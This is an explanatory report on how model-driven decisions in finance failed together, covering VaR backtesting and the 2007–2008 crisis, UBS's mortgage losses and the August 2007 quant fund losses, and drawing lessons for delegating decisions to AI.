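# Lessons from Algorithmic Finance Failures for Delegating Institutional Decisions to AI

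## What financial institutions delegate to models, and what correlated failure means

Algorithmic finance is the use of computer models to make financial decisions or to shape the decisions people make. In the 1990s, large banks began using statistical models of risk to set limits on their trading. Investment funds wrote programs that picked securities by formula, and by the late 2000s, programs were sending many of the orders on US stock exchanges without a person approving each one.

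Some of the failures that followed hurt a single firm. Others hit many firms within the same week, or the same few minutes, because those firms relied on similar models, held similar investments or followed similar rules for cutting their losses. These failures matter outside finance too, because institutions of many kinds now hand decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) and often buy it from the same few developers.

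### Four kinds of delegated decision

A firm delegates a decision to a model whenever the model's output determines the outcome in practice, even if a person formally approves it. For example, a bank's risk model determines how much risk the bank holds, even though it places no trades. Senior managers cannot inspect every position each day, so they set a limit on a risk measure that a model computes. This is often Value-at-Risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will not exceed over a set period with a set probability. A trading desk with a $10 million limit on its one-day 99% VaR can trade much as it likes while the estimate stays below the limit, but must shrink its positions once the estimate goes above it.

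Quantitative hedge funds use models to decide what to buy and sell. (Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, and they often borrow to invest.) A program might rank three thousand stocks each morning by some measure of cheapness, then buy the top tenth and bet against the bottom tenth. People choose the measure and can switch the program off, but they don't evaluate each of the several hundred trades.

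Execution is a narrower task. When people at a pension fund decide to sell a million shares, offering them all at once would drive the price down, so the fund gives the order to an algorithm that splits it into small pieces and chooses the timing and size of each. The algorithm therefore controls the pace of selling, which can matter more than the decision to sell when the market is volatile.

Firms also have to decide whether to trust a model at all, and this is the easiest decision to make without noticing. Someone must approve the model, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and order a correction when they differ. In practice, a firm may leave these tasks to the team that built the model or the vendor that sold it, or rely on a test the model passed years ago.

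The danger in delegating decisions to a model is overreliance, which means acting on its output beyond what its tested reliability justifies, or without a working way to notice and correct its errors. Suppose a lender tests a credit model on loans from years when house prices rose, then uses it unchanged to approve loans while prices fall. Even if the model passed every test, the lender is overrelying on it, because no test covered falling prices.

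### Leverage, liquidity and forced sales

A model's error becomes expensive mainly through leverage, which is investing with borrowed money. Leverage multiplies gains and losses relative to the investor's own capital. A fund that has $10 million and borrows $90 million can hold $100 million of bonds. If the bonds lose 5% of their value, the fund loses $5 million, half of its capital.

The fund now holds $95 million of bonds on $5 million of capital, a ratio of 19 to 1. If its lenders or its own risk rules limit it to 10 to 1, it can hold only $50 million and must sell $45 million of bonds to repay debt. Selling assets to reduce borrowing is called deleveraging, and funds often do it because of losses, lenders' demands for more collateral (margin calls) or risk limits. Here, a 5% fall in price has forced the fund to sell nearly half its bonds, whatever its managers think they are worth.

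How badly this goes depends on liquidity, which is how easily an asset can be traded in large amounts without changing its price. A seller can sell $45 million of US government bonds in minutes at close to the quoted price. Selling the same amount of stock in a small company might take days or require a steep discount.

Much of the liquidity in modern markets comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker might bid $99.98 for a share and offer it at $100.02, hoping to earn four cents on each share bought and sold. Four cents is poor compensation for the risk when prices swing by dollars, so market makers tend to widen the gap or withdraw just when many others need to sell.

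These mechanics now operate in government bond markets. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds use relatively high leverage in many of those markets and pursue similar strategies across countries. The Bank's market intelligence suggested that deleveraging by such funds had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields (a bond's yield rises as its price falls). The effect on other markets, including UK government bonds, was limited.

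### Why shared errors do not average out

Correlated failure means many institutions make the same harmful error or act at the same time, so their losses add up instead of averaging out.

Suppose N banks each estimate the same quantity, such as the share of a certain class of mortgage that will default. Suppose also that each bank's error has mean zero and variance σ² (the average squared error), and that the errors of any two banks have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, one bank's error does not tend to rise or fall with another's. If ρ is 1, all the banks make the same error.

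The variance of the banks' average error is the sum of the covariances over all N² ordered pairs of banks, divided by N². In N of those pairs a bank meets itself, and each contributes σ². The other N(N−1) pairs contribute ρσ² each. So the variance of the average is

[Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1−ρ)σ²/N comes from errors specific to each bank and shrinks as banks join. The term ρσ² comes from errors the banks share, so adding banks does not reduce it. With 100 banks and σ² = 1, the variance is 0.01 when ρ = 0 and 0.007 + 0.3 = 0.307 when ρ = 0.3, about thirty times as large.

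| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average error, N = 100 | Standard deviation | Independent banks that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.0595 | 0.24 | about 17 |
| 0.3 | 0.307 | 0.55 | about 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A hundred banks whose errors correlate at 0.3 protect the system about as well as three banks that err independently (right-hand column). Going from 100 banks to 1,000 barely helps, since the variance only falls from 0.307 to 0.3007. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be easy to miss in a small sample, removes most of the benefit of having many banks.

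Correlation can make mass failure more likely without making any single bank less safe. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is one, whether or not the failures are linked. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more banks fail in the same year is below one in a million. If all the banks depend on one model and fail exactly when it does, the chance that all 100 fail together is 1%. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see the same 1% risk in both cases.

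The formula assumes that actors decide separately and that their decisions don't change what they are predicting. For example, it treats mortgage defaults as unaffected by the banks' estimates. This is a serious limit in markets, where the actors' decisions change the prices they are all trying to predict.

The formula leaves out losses that happen without any estimation error, as the leveraged fund from earlier shows. Suppose a hundred identical funds each hold $100 million of the same bonds on $10 million of capital, and must keep their holdings at ten times their capital. If the price falls by 1%, each fund has $9 million of capital and must sell $9 million of bonds to bring its holdings down to $90 million. If the combined sale of $900 million pushes the price down by another 1%, each fund's capital falls to $8.1 million and each must sell again. After two falls of 1%, the funds have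 lost 19% of their capital, before counting any loss on the sales themselves. None of them has misestimated anything, so every error in the formula is zero and the variance it gives is also zero.

Endogenous risk, which market participants create by reacting, was central to what went wrong with VaR in 2007–2008. Central bankers have the same worry about AI. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered how AI agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction, might behave when many of them respond to similar information. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), deposits and investments could move faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each system works as its owner intended.

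### What institutions can share

Institutions can fail together because of at least four things they may have in common. They may use the same model or training data, and so tend to misjudge the same borrowers or the same market. They may hold the same position, so that one holder's sale lowers the value of what the others hold. They may follow the same rule for reacting to losses, such as the 10-to-1 limit above, and so all sell on the same day. Or they may rely on the same provider, whose breakdown interrupts all of them at once.

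These sources of correlated failure need separate treatment because fixing one can leave the others in place. Two funds can develop their models in secret from each other and still own the same stocks. If two banks run unrelated models on servers rented from the same cloud company, an outage would stop both banks, but their models need not make the same mistakes. Conversely, firms that run the same open model on their own machines may make the same mistakes even though they share no provider.

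Shared providers are the easiest of the four to count. In 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, surveyed those firms on their use of AI. Outside suppliers accounted for 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated as highly material to their business, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Two years earlier, the figures were 33% and 35%. Of the relationships with cloud and computing providers that firms reported, 79% were with the three largest providers, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The UK Treasury has placed four companies (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) under a special regime for critical suppliers. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive,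 warned that one breakdown at a supplier shared by thousands of firms could be felt throughout finance.

The development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, is similarly concentrated. In an international survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic. Firms could name several developers, and the figures don't show which decisions involve the models. They measure exposure to a common supplier, not ρ. Experiments are needed to determine whether models from different developers also make similar errors, and so produce what researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

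### How much financial firms delegate to AI now

Most financial firms use AI, but very few let it make decisions alone. In the 2026 UK survey, which the two regulators published on 26 October, 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI in some form. The share was 75% in the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Part of the rise may come from a different mix of respondents, and the regulators caution against direct comparison.

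A smaller group of 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which asked about AI agents. DIGIT reported that 80% of them had deployed agents that support human decisions and 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules. At 22% of the firms, agents worked with conditional autonomy, meaning that a person had to approve certain actions. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy to start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. That is about two firms, so we can conclude little more than that very few firms had done this. A 2024 survey also reported a figure of 2%, but that was the share of AI uses, not of firms, that involved fully autonomous decisions.

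Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of the firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to make trading decisions by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. But the questions about agents do not cover conventional trading programs, which have traded for many years without a person approving each trade.

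The Cambridge survey of 352 financial firms worldwide, with data from October 2025 to January 2026, found a broadly similar pattern. About 81% of firms were at least piloting AI and 52% were at least piloting agents, but only 23% had taken agents beyond a pilot. Participation was voluntary, firms assessed themselves, and smaller institutions were a relatively large share of the sample, so the results are weak evidence about the biggest banks.

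Firms could already buy more autonomy than they use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also asked AI vendors about their most autonomous product. For 24% of vendors, it runs with no human involvement, and for another 26%, it acts by itself while a person can step in. What vendors sell is weak evidence of what their customers use, but it suggests that a lack of available technology is no longer what holds firms back.

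Many firms seem to have limited ability to check the AI systems they buy, which could lead to overreliance. Wraight reported that 77% of respondents to the UK survey said they had deep knowledge of AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% said so of systems from outside suppliers. Most (81%) relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. While 94% of firms had a firm-wide AI policy, only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

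Supervisors have even less data on correlation across firms. Of the financial authorities that answered the Cambridge survey's question about this, 5% collect data on AI-driven market correlations, and 57% have no plans to start within two years.

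## Value-at-Risk and the crisis of 2007–2008

In the 2000s, supervisors knew far more about banks' VaR models than they know today about banks' AI. They approved each model before a bank could use it to set its capital, and they tracked how often losses exceeded its estimates. But they did this one bank at a time, and in the second half of 2007 many banks' models failed at once.

### How to compute VaR

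A portfolio's VaR at confidence level α is the smallest amount ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α, where L is the portfolio's loss over a set period and a gain counts as a negative loss. A portfolio should therefore lose more than its one-day 99% VaR on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year.

Take a $100 million holding of shares that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, put the index's daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns) at an average of 0.7% in 2004–2006. If returns are normally distributed around zero, 1% of days bring a loss of more than 2.33 standard deviations. So

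VaR = 2.33 × 0.007 × $100 million = $1.63 million

Historical simulation uses past market movements instead of assuming a normal distribution. The bank calculates what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each of, say, the past 500 days and ranks the results. Suppose the six largest losses are $3.4 million, $2.6 million, $2.2 million, $2.0 million, $1.9 million and $1.8 million. Losses exceeded $1.8 million on five of the 500 days, or 1%, so the VaR is $1.8 million.

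Large banks calculate VaR for portfolios that depend on thousands of prices and interest rates. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) used confidential Federal Reserve data to study five large US banks. Three of the five used standard historical simulation. The banks' data windows ranged from one to five years, and new market data took about a month on average to enter the models.

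VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond the threshold. If the worst day in the example had cost $30 million instead of $3.4 million, the VaR would still be $1.8 million. Expected shortfall, the average of the losses that exceed VaR, would rise from $2.4 million to $7.7 million.

VaR also leaves out conditions absent from the data window. Suppose the S&P 500's daily volatility triples to 2.1% while the bank still uses 0.7%. A loss of $1.63 million is now less than 0.8 standard deviations, so losses will exceed the portfolio's "99%" VaR on more than one day in five. Reports of extreme moves, such as the 25-standard-deviation moves a Goldman Sachs executive described in August 2007, often rely on a standard deviation measured in calmer times.

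### The 1996 rules and the backtest

In 1996 the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the leading economies agree on common standards, changed its rules on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could now use its own model to calculate the capital required for its trading business. The requirement was at least three times the bank's ten-day 99% VaR.

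This gave banks a reason to prefer models that produced low numbers. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) was meant to counter that incentive. Every quarter, the bank compares its one-day VaR with its actual trading results over the past 250 days and counts the exceptions, the days when it lost more than its VaR. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average, and a higher count raises the multiplier.

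| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the model covers 99% of days | Chance if it covers 98% | Chance if it covers 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.4–3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The three columns on the right, derived from the Committee's own probability tables, show how weak the test is. A model that covers 97% of days has three times as many exceptions as it should, yet it has about a one in eight chance of landing in the green zone and less than a one in four chance of landing in the red. The Committee openly accepted this limitation. A bank in the yellow zone had to show that its model was sound or accept a higher multiplier.

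These probabilities assume that exceptions on different days are independent, which is least true in a crisis. The Committee foresaw that a "major regime shift" in markets could by itself cause many exceptions, even for an accurate model. It allowed supervisors to respond more leniently, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

The test also cannot detect correlation between banks. If twenty banks each had four exceptions in a year, all on the same four days, all of them would be in the green zone.

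### Exceptions at named banks

Banks report their exceptions in public filings. The table combines Jorion's figures with those in *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015), by the risk-software company Northstar Risk. A dash means neither source gives a figure. Banks that use 95% VaR should expect about 13 exceptions a year, so their counts are not directly comparable with those of the other banks.

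| Bank | Confidence level | Expected per year | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 2–3 | 0 | 29 | – |
| Bank of America | 99% | 2–3 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2–3 | 2 | 9 | 25 |
| JPMorgan | 99% | 2–3 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 13 | 0 | 27 | – |
| Morgan Stanley | 95% | 13 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 13 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 13 | 1 | 4 | – |

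The timing was similar across banks. UBS had 16 exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007). In the same quarter, Bear Stearns had ten and Credit Suisse had seven. Merrill Lynch admitted that its VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses".

Banks' VaR models produced too few exceptions before the crisis and too many during it. Northstar Risk counted 12 exceptions at seven firms in 2002–2006, where accurate models would have produced about 141. One likely reason for the low count is that banks included fees and other steady income in their trading results, which made losses rarer. Banks may also have preferred to overstate VaR slightly rather than risk a higher multiplier, though this can't explain why they understated it in the crisis.

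Over a long enough period, the two errors can cancel out. O'Brien and Szerszen found that for four of their five banks, the share of days with an exception from the early 2000s through the crisis was statistically indistinguishable from the correct 1%. But almost all the exceptions came after June 2007. During the crisis, three of the banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on about 5% and 10%. Most of these models would have passed a test of their average exception rate, despite failing during the crisis.

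Having few exceptions didn't prove that a bank was safe either. Lehman Brothers had only four in 2007 and went bankrupt in September 2008. The number of exceptions doesn't measure how much risk a bank is taking. As Northstar Risk pointed out, a bank that doubles all its positions doubles both its losses and its VaR, so it has as many exceptions as before.

### What UBS found when it investigated itself

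In April 2008, UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, published a report to its shareholders explaining its large losses on US mortgages. By then its write-downs (reductions in the stated value of its assets) exceeded $37 billion, according to AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008). The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the country's bank regulator, also investigated and confirmed the bank's account in all relevant respects. Its report, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), put the write-downs at about $42.8 billion by the middle of that year.

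UBS lost the most on an investment it considered almost riskless. Its traders built collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool mortgage-backed securities and divide the income into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one, called super senior, takes losses only after the others are wiped out. Super senior tranches paid too little interest to attract many buyers, so UBS kept them, and it held about $50 billion of them just before the crisis.

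Credit rating agencies gave these tranches AAA, their highest grade. UBS's risk model used the record of ordinary AAA corporate bonds to estimate how much the tranches' prices might move, according to Jorion's account of the bank's report. But a super senior tranche behaves differently from those bonds. It is safe as long as only a few mortgages default at once. If house prices fall across the country, many mortgages default together, and the losses use up the lower tranches and can quickly reach the super senior one.

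The ratings therefore depended on the correlation between defaults, the ρ of the earlier formula. According to Jorion, the rating agencies had set it too low because they estimated it with data from years when house prices were rising. Any bank that relied on their ratings inherited the same error.

UBS's own methods then made the position almost invisible in internal reports. The bank bought protection covering only the first 2–4% of losses on some tranches, but treated those tranches as fully hedged. Senior managers' reports showed figures net of hedges, so they left these holdings out. Because the bank considered super senior tranches "VaR neutral", they did not appear in key risk reports either, and most business lines had no limit on the face value they could hold.

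Stress tests estimate losses in an imagined crisis, so they should have caught what VaR missed. But UBS based both on five years of mostly benign data, according to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management* (2008). The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the bank had considered harsher assumptions and discarded them as unrealistic. UBS's own research analysts published plenty of evidence that the subprime market was deteriorating, though even they did not expect losses on AAA securities. Meanwhile, the teams that dealt in these investments were asking for higher risk limits.

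UBS clearly relied too much on its VaR model and on the ratings. It had almost no evidence of how either would perform when house prices fell, and no other measure that would have exposed an error. It did not understand the extent of its exposure until August 2007. Risk.net's *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* (2008) reported that UBS removed US mortgages from its daily VaR in early 2008, calling VaR "neither an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions" nor a suitable tool for controlling them.

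UBS lost more than most of its competitors, but the Commission concluded that virtually all other market participants had misjudged these risks in the same way, and that supervisors had missed them too.

### How VaR limits can create risk

UBS measured its risk badly, but a separate criticism of VaR applies even when every bank measures its risk well. Danielsson and Shin made this criticism in *Endogenous Risk* (2002), five years before the crisis, using London's Millennium Bridge as an example.

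When London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, it swayed so violently that the authorities had to close it. The engineers had reason to think that the sideways forces of thousands of people walking at random would cancel out. But once the bridge moved a little, everyone on it adjusted their balance at the same moment, which pushed the bridge further and made them adjust again. A thousand people were very unlikely to fall into step by chance, but they were almost certain to do so once the bridge was moving.

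Danielsson and Shin argued that risk models treat markets like a roulette wheel, which spins the same way however people bet. Markets are closer to poker, because the outcome depends on what the other players do. The difference is small when investors hold varied positions and follow varied strategies. It becomes dangerous when many hold similar positions and must react to losses in the same way, as VaR limits can require. The sequence is as follows:

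1. Some outside event makes prices more volatile.
2. Risk models take in the new prices, and the VaR of existing positions rises.
3. Firms that were close to their VaR limits are now above them.
4. These firms sell to get back under their limits.
5. Their sales push prices down and make them more volatile still, which returns the process to step 2.

Suppose 50 firms hold the same shares, each under a one-day 99% VaR limit of $10 million. At a daily volatility of 1%, each firm can hold up to $10 million / (2.33 × 0.01) = $429 million of the shares, and each holds that much. If measured volatility then doubles to 2%, each firm can hold only $215 million and must sell half its shares. Together, the firms sell $10.7 billion.

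Suppose each $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.5%. The price falls by 5.4%, and each firm's remaining shares are worth $203 million. The models now have to take in this fall. A common method calculates the new variance as 94% of the old variance plus 6% of the latest squared return:

0.94 × (2%)² + 0.06 × (5.4%)² ≈ (2.3%)²

At this volatility, the limit allows about $183 million, so each firm must sell another $20 million. These sales lower the price by only 0.5%, and the selling stops. In a thinner market, where each $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%, each firm would have to sell about $60 million in the second round.

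As with the leveraged funds described earlier, no firm here made a mistake. *Risk Appetite and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2009) turned the argument into a full mathematical model. It defined the true level of risk as a fixed point, which is a level that traders reproduce when they perceive it and act on it. In the model, VaR limits make the returns on different assets correlated even when the news about each asset is independent. If a bank spreads its money over unrelated assets, they may therefore still fall together when firms with similar limits have to sell.

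The stock market crash of October 1987 is good evidence that selling by formula can do this, although VaR played no part in it. Investors with about $100 billion of shares used portfolio insurance, a method that sells shares as their price falls. In the three trading days before the crash, the market fell by about 10%. Under the formulas, investors should have sold $12 billion of shares, but they had sold only $4 billion. Drawing on the official US inquiry, Danielsson and Shin described the rest as pent-up selling pressure when the market opened on Monday 19 October.

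The evidence that VaR itself drove a fast spiral in 2007–2008 is weaker. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the VaRs of their five banks rose together during the crisis, but over months. They doubted that such slow models could produce the strong feedback the theory predicts. The arithmetic supports their doubt, since a one-day fall of 5.4% would have raised measured volatility only from 2% to about 2.02% if the firms in the example had weighted the past 250 days equally.

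Limits may not have been very strict in practice either. Campbell's *The risk of value-at-risk* reports that VaR at the world's leading banks rose sharply in 2008, most of all in the last quarter. A bank at a fixed VaR limit could not have reported a much higher VaR, so many banks must have been well below their limits or raised them. A bank can also change its model to get back under a limit, as JPMorgan did in 2012. A slower spiral remains plausible, in which banks cut their positions over several months as VaR and capital requirements rose.

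This points to a trade-off between the accuracy of each bank's model and the stability of the market. O'Brien and Szerszen also tested a simple model that adapts quickly to recent volatility. During the crisis, it had fewer exceptions than the banks' own models, and its exceptions did not cluster. It was a better model by the usual standards, but if every bank had used it to enforce strict limits, they would all have had to sell sooner and at the same time.

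### Was VaR misused rather than wrong?

Jorion, who wrote a well-known textbook on VaR, defended the method. He argued that VaR was never an estimate of the worst possible loss, and that a bank with a perfect model will still occasionally lose more than its VaR. He also noted that Goldman Sachs's losses exceeded its VaR less often in 2007 than its confidence level implied, while UBS's did so about ten times as often as expected.

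Goldman also used its backtest as intended. In December 2006, its managers noticed that losses on the mortgage desk had exceeded VaR several days in a row. They investigated and then cut the firm's exposure, well before the worst losses. In Jorion's account, banks that did badly tended to rely on credit ratings instead of valuing complex securities themselves, and their senior managers often ignored warnings from risk staff.

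This defence fits UBS well. The bank's worst errors were treating a CDO tranche as a corporate bond and a partial hedge as a full one. Any risk measure would have failed with those inputs. Expected shortfall, for example, would also have looked reassuringly low if computed from the same AAA bond prices.

The defence is weaker for the industry as a whole. O'Brien and Szerszen found too many exceptions during the crisis at all five banks they studied, and in their own faster model. Before the crisis, almost no bank's VaR was well calibrated. If nearly every large bank misuses a tool in the same way, it makes little sense to blame each bank separately. The backtest also came too late to help UBS, which had no exceptions in the first half of 2007, while its holdings of super senior tranches were still growing.

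The defence also doesn't address Danielsson and Shin's argument, which assumes that firms use VaR correctly. Goldman could reduce its exposure because other institutions were still willing to take it on. If every bank had read the same warning in December 2006 and tried to sell that week, there would have been few buyers, and the crisis might have started earlier. A smaller build-up of mortgage risk would still have been an improvement, but good risk management at one bank doesn't show that all banks could have escaped in the same way.

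### Stressed VaR, expected shortfall and March 2020

The Basel Committee's first major reform, in 2009, addressed the period of market data used to calculate VaR. Banks had to add a second capital charge based on stressed VaR, which applies market data from a year of severe stress, such as 2008, to the bank's current portfolio. As a result, a few calm years could no longer lower the total capital requirement as much.

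Stressed VaR also weakens the feedback, because it doesn't rise when current markets become more volatile. Suppose a bank has a VaR of $10 million and a stressed VaR of $30 million, each with a multiplier of three, so its capital requirement is $120 million. If current volatility doubles, VaR rises to $20 million and the requirement rises by 25%, to $150 million. Under the old rule, the requirement would have doubled. But a trading desk whose limit uses current VaR must still cut its positions by half. And if most banks choose 2008 as their year of stress, they have a reason to avoid the same assets, which could make their portfolios more alike.

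The Committee's later reform calculates capital from expected shortfall instead of VaR, at a 97.5% confidence level and with data from a period of stress. For normally distributed returns, the change of measure makes almost no difference, since 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations and 99% VaR is 2.33. The requirement rises when extreme losses are larger than the normal distribution predicts, because expected shortfall, unlike VaR, takes into account the size of losses beyond the threshold.

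However, expected shortfall is harder to estimate because it depends on the size of a few rare losses. O'Brien and Szerszen's estimates were reasonably close before the crisis but imprecise and too low during it. Expected shortfall also rises with volatility, as VaR does, so a bank that based its daily limits on current expected shortfall would face the same pressure to sell.

The pandemic tested the 2009 rules in March 2020. After a calm 2019, VaR was low when markets fell, and many banks had several exceptions within weeks. The backtest would have raised their multipliers, and so their capital requirements, in the middle of the sell-off. To prevent this, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the effect of new exceptions, and the European Central Bank lowered part of the multiplier for the banks it supervises. The EU then changed its law so that supervisors could let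 banks disregard exceptions that did not result from faults in their models.

Danielsson and Shin recount that UK authorities did something similar for life insurers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They suspended a test that required insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in share prices, because it might have forced them to sell shares. In both cases, supervisors had to recognise the feedback quickly and decide to relax a rule. Stressed VaR had reduced the problem but not removed the need for such decisions.

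The change to expected shortfall was still incomplete in 2026. Canada and Japan introduced the new rules in 2024 and Switzerland in 2025. The EU and the UK postponed them until January 2027, and the UK gave banks that use their own models another year. US regulators proposed a version in 2023, then began redrafting it after banks objected. Many of the world's largest trading banks therefore still calculate their capital from VaR and stressed VaR.

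The new rules still include backtesting. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* applies it to individual trading desks, so one desk's losses are harder to hide in a bank's total. The 250-day zones of 1996 also remain in use, for example in the Saudi central bank's rulebook, where *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones* calls the yellow zone amber.

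## The losses of quantitative hedge funds in August 2007

In August 2007, while UBS was discovering the extent of its mortgage holdings, some of the most successful hedge funds reported record losses. These funds owned mainly shares, not mortgages, and almost all of them used computer models to choose their shares. Most other investors in shares noticed nothing unusual until the Thursday of the worst week.

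The fullest public account comes from Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Lo was also chief scientific officer of an investment firm, but neither had access to any affected fund's trades. They simulated simple strategies with market data to infer what the funds had probably done. They call their account a hypothesis and ask readers to be sceptical of it.

### How a long/short equity fund works

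A long/short equity fund buys shares it expects to do well and sells short those it expects to do badly. To sell a share short, the fund borrows it, sells it and buys it back later, so it gains if the price falls. A fund with equal amounts on both sides is roughly market-neutral, meaning that a general rise or fall in share prices hardly affects it. If a fund has $100 million on each side, and the shares it owns rise by 4% while those it has sold short rise by 2%, it gains $4 million and loses $2 million, for a net gain of $2 million.

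Ordinary US margin rules required $100 million of capital for this portfolio, so the $2 million would be a return of 2%. A broker-dealer could sometimes support the same portfolio with $25 million, which would make the return 8%. Practitioners calculate leverage by adding the long and short positions and dividing by capital, which gives ratios of 2:1 and 8:1. By convention, they treat returns at 2:1 as unleveraged.

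Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a "contrarian" strategy that dates from 1990. Every day it buys the stocks that did worse than average on the previous day and sells short those that did better. With N stocks, the position in stock i on day t is

ω(i,t) = −(1/N) × [R(i,t−1) − R(m,t−1)]

where R(i,t−1) is the stock's return on the previous day and R(m,t−1) is the average return of all N stocks. If three stocks returned +3%, 0% and −3% yesterday, the strategy sells the first short, ignores the second and buys an equal amount of the third. If the first then falls by 1% and the third rises by 1%, the unleveraged return is 2%.

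The strategy makes money when yesterday's price moves partly reverse, much as a market maker does by buying from people in a hurry to sell. It loses when prices keep moving in the same direction, which can happen when someone takes days to sell a large portfolio. Khandani and Lo therefore used it to detect such sales. They ignored trading costs, so the strategy's returns are not what a real fund would have earned.

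### Why independent funds held similar portfolios

Quantitative funds kept their models secret, but they built them from the same historical share prices and company accounts, so they found much the same patterns. For example, shares that were cheap relative to the company's assets tended to do well, as did shares that had risen over the previous several months. Academics had published many of these patterns. Many funds also used risk models from the same few vendors, such as MSCI Barra and Northfield, which made their portfolios more alike.

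The overlap extended beyond hedge funds. So-called 130/30 funds, which hold $130 of long positions and $30 of short ones for every $100 invested, mostly chose shares by similar methods. Many human stock pickers looked at the same financial ratios.

As investors put more money into these strategies, the strategies became less profitable. The contrarian strategy's average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Over the same period, assets in the two relevant categories of one hedge fund database grew rapidly to more than $160 billion. Khandani and Lo calculated that by 2007 the strategy needed leverage of almost 9:1 to match its 1998 return. They reported that ratios of 4:1 to 10:1 were common among market-neutral funds. So as more funds held similar positions, each fund probably also became less able to survive a loss.

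### The week of 6 August, day by day

The trouble probably began in the mortgage market. Two Bear Stearns credit funds had collapsed in June, and Sowood, another hedge fund firm, lost more than half its value in July. Firms that owned both mortgages and shares had a reason to sell the shares, because they could sell them quickly.

The table uses Khandani and Lo's 2007 figures to show how the simulated contrarian strategy performed in the week that followed. The weekly totals add up the daily results without compounding, which assumes that a fund reset its positions to the same size each day.

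| Day | S&P 500 | Contrarian strategy, unleveraged | Contrarian strategy, 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 August | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Week | +1.57% | −0.43% | −1.72% |

On Monday, daily figures showed nothing wrong. On Tuesday and Wednesday, the strategy lost heavily while the S&P 500 rose and bonds and currencies were calm. By then many funds had lost so much that they reduced their positions, by choice or because their lenders' limits required it. Their sales added to Thursday's losses. The broader market also fell that day, partly because of news about mortgages, including a French bank's decision to freeze three funds.

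On Friday, prices largely reversed. A fund that held its positions all week at 8:1 leverage would have lost less than 2%. A fund that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have lost about 25% and then recovered only 12 points, ending the week down 13.5%. Most risk rules require funds to cut risk after a large loss, but here doing so made part of a temporary loss permanent.

Khandani and Lo collected press reports of the funds' actual losses. A leading Renaissance Technologies fund had lost 8.7% for the month by about 9 August, one of Highbridge's funds had lost 18%, and Tykhe Capital's largest fund had lost about 20%. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30% in a week. AQR, Barclays Global Investors and DE Shaw also disclosed significant losses, according to Risk.net's *Billion-dollar losses as quant funds battle volatility surge*.

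### Looking for the first sales

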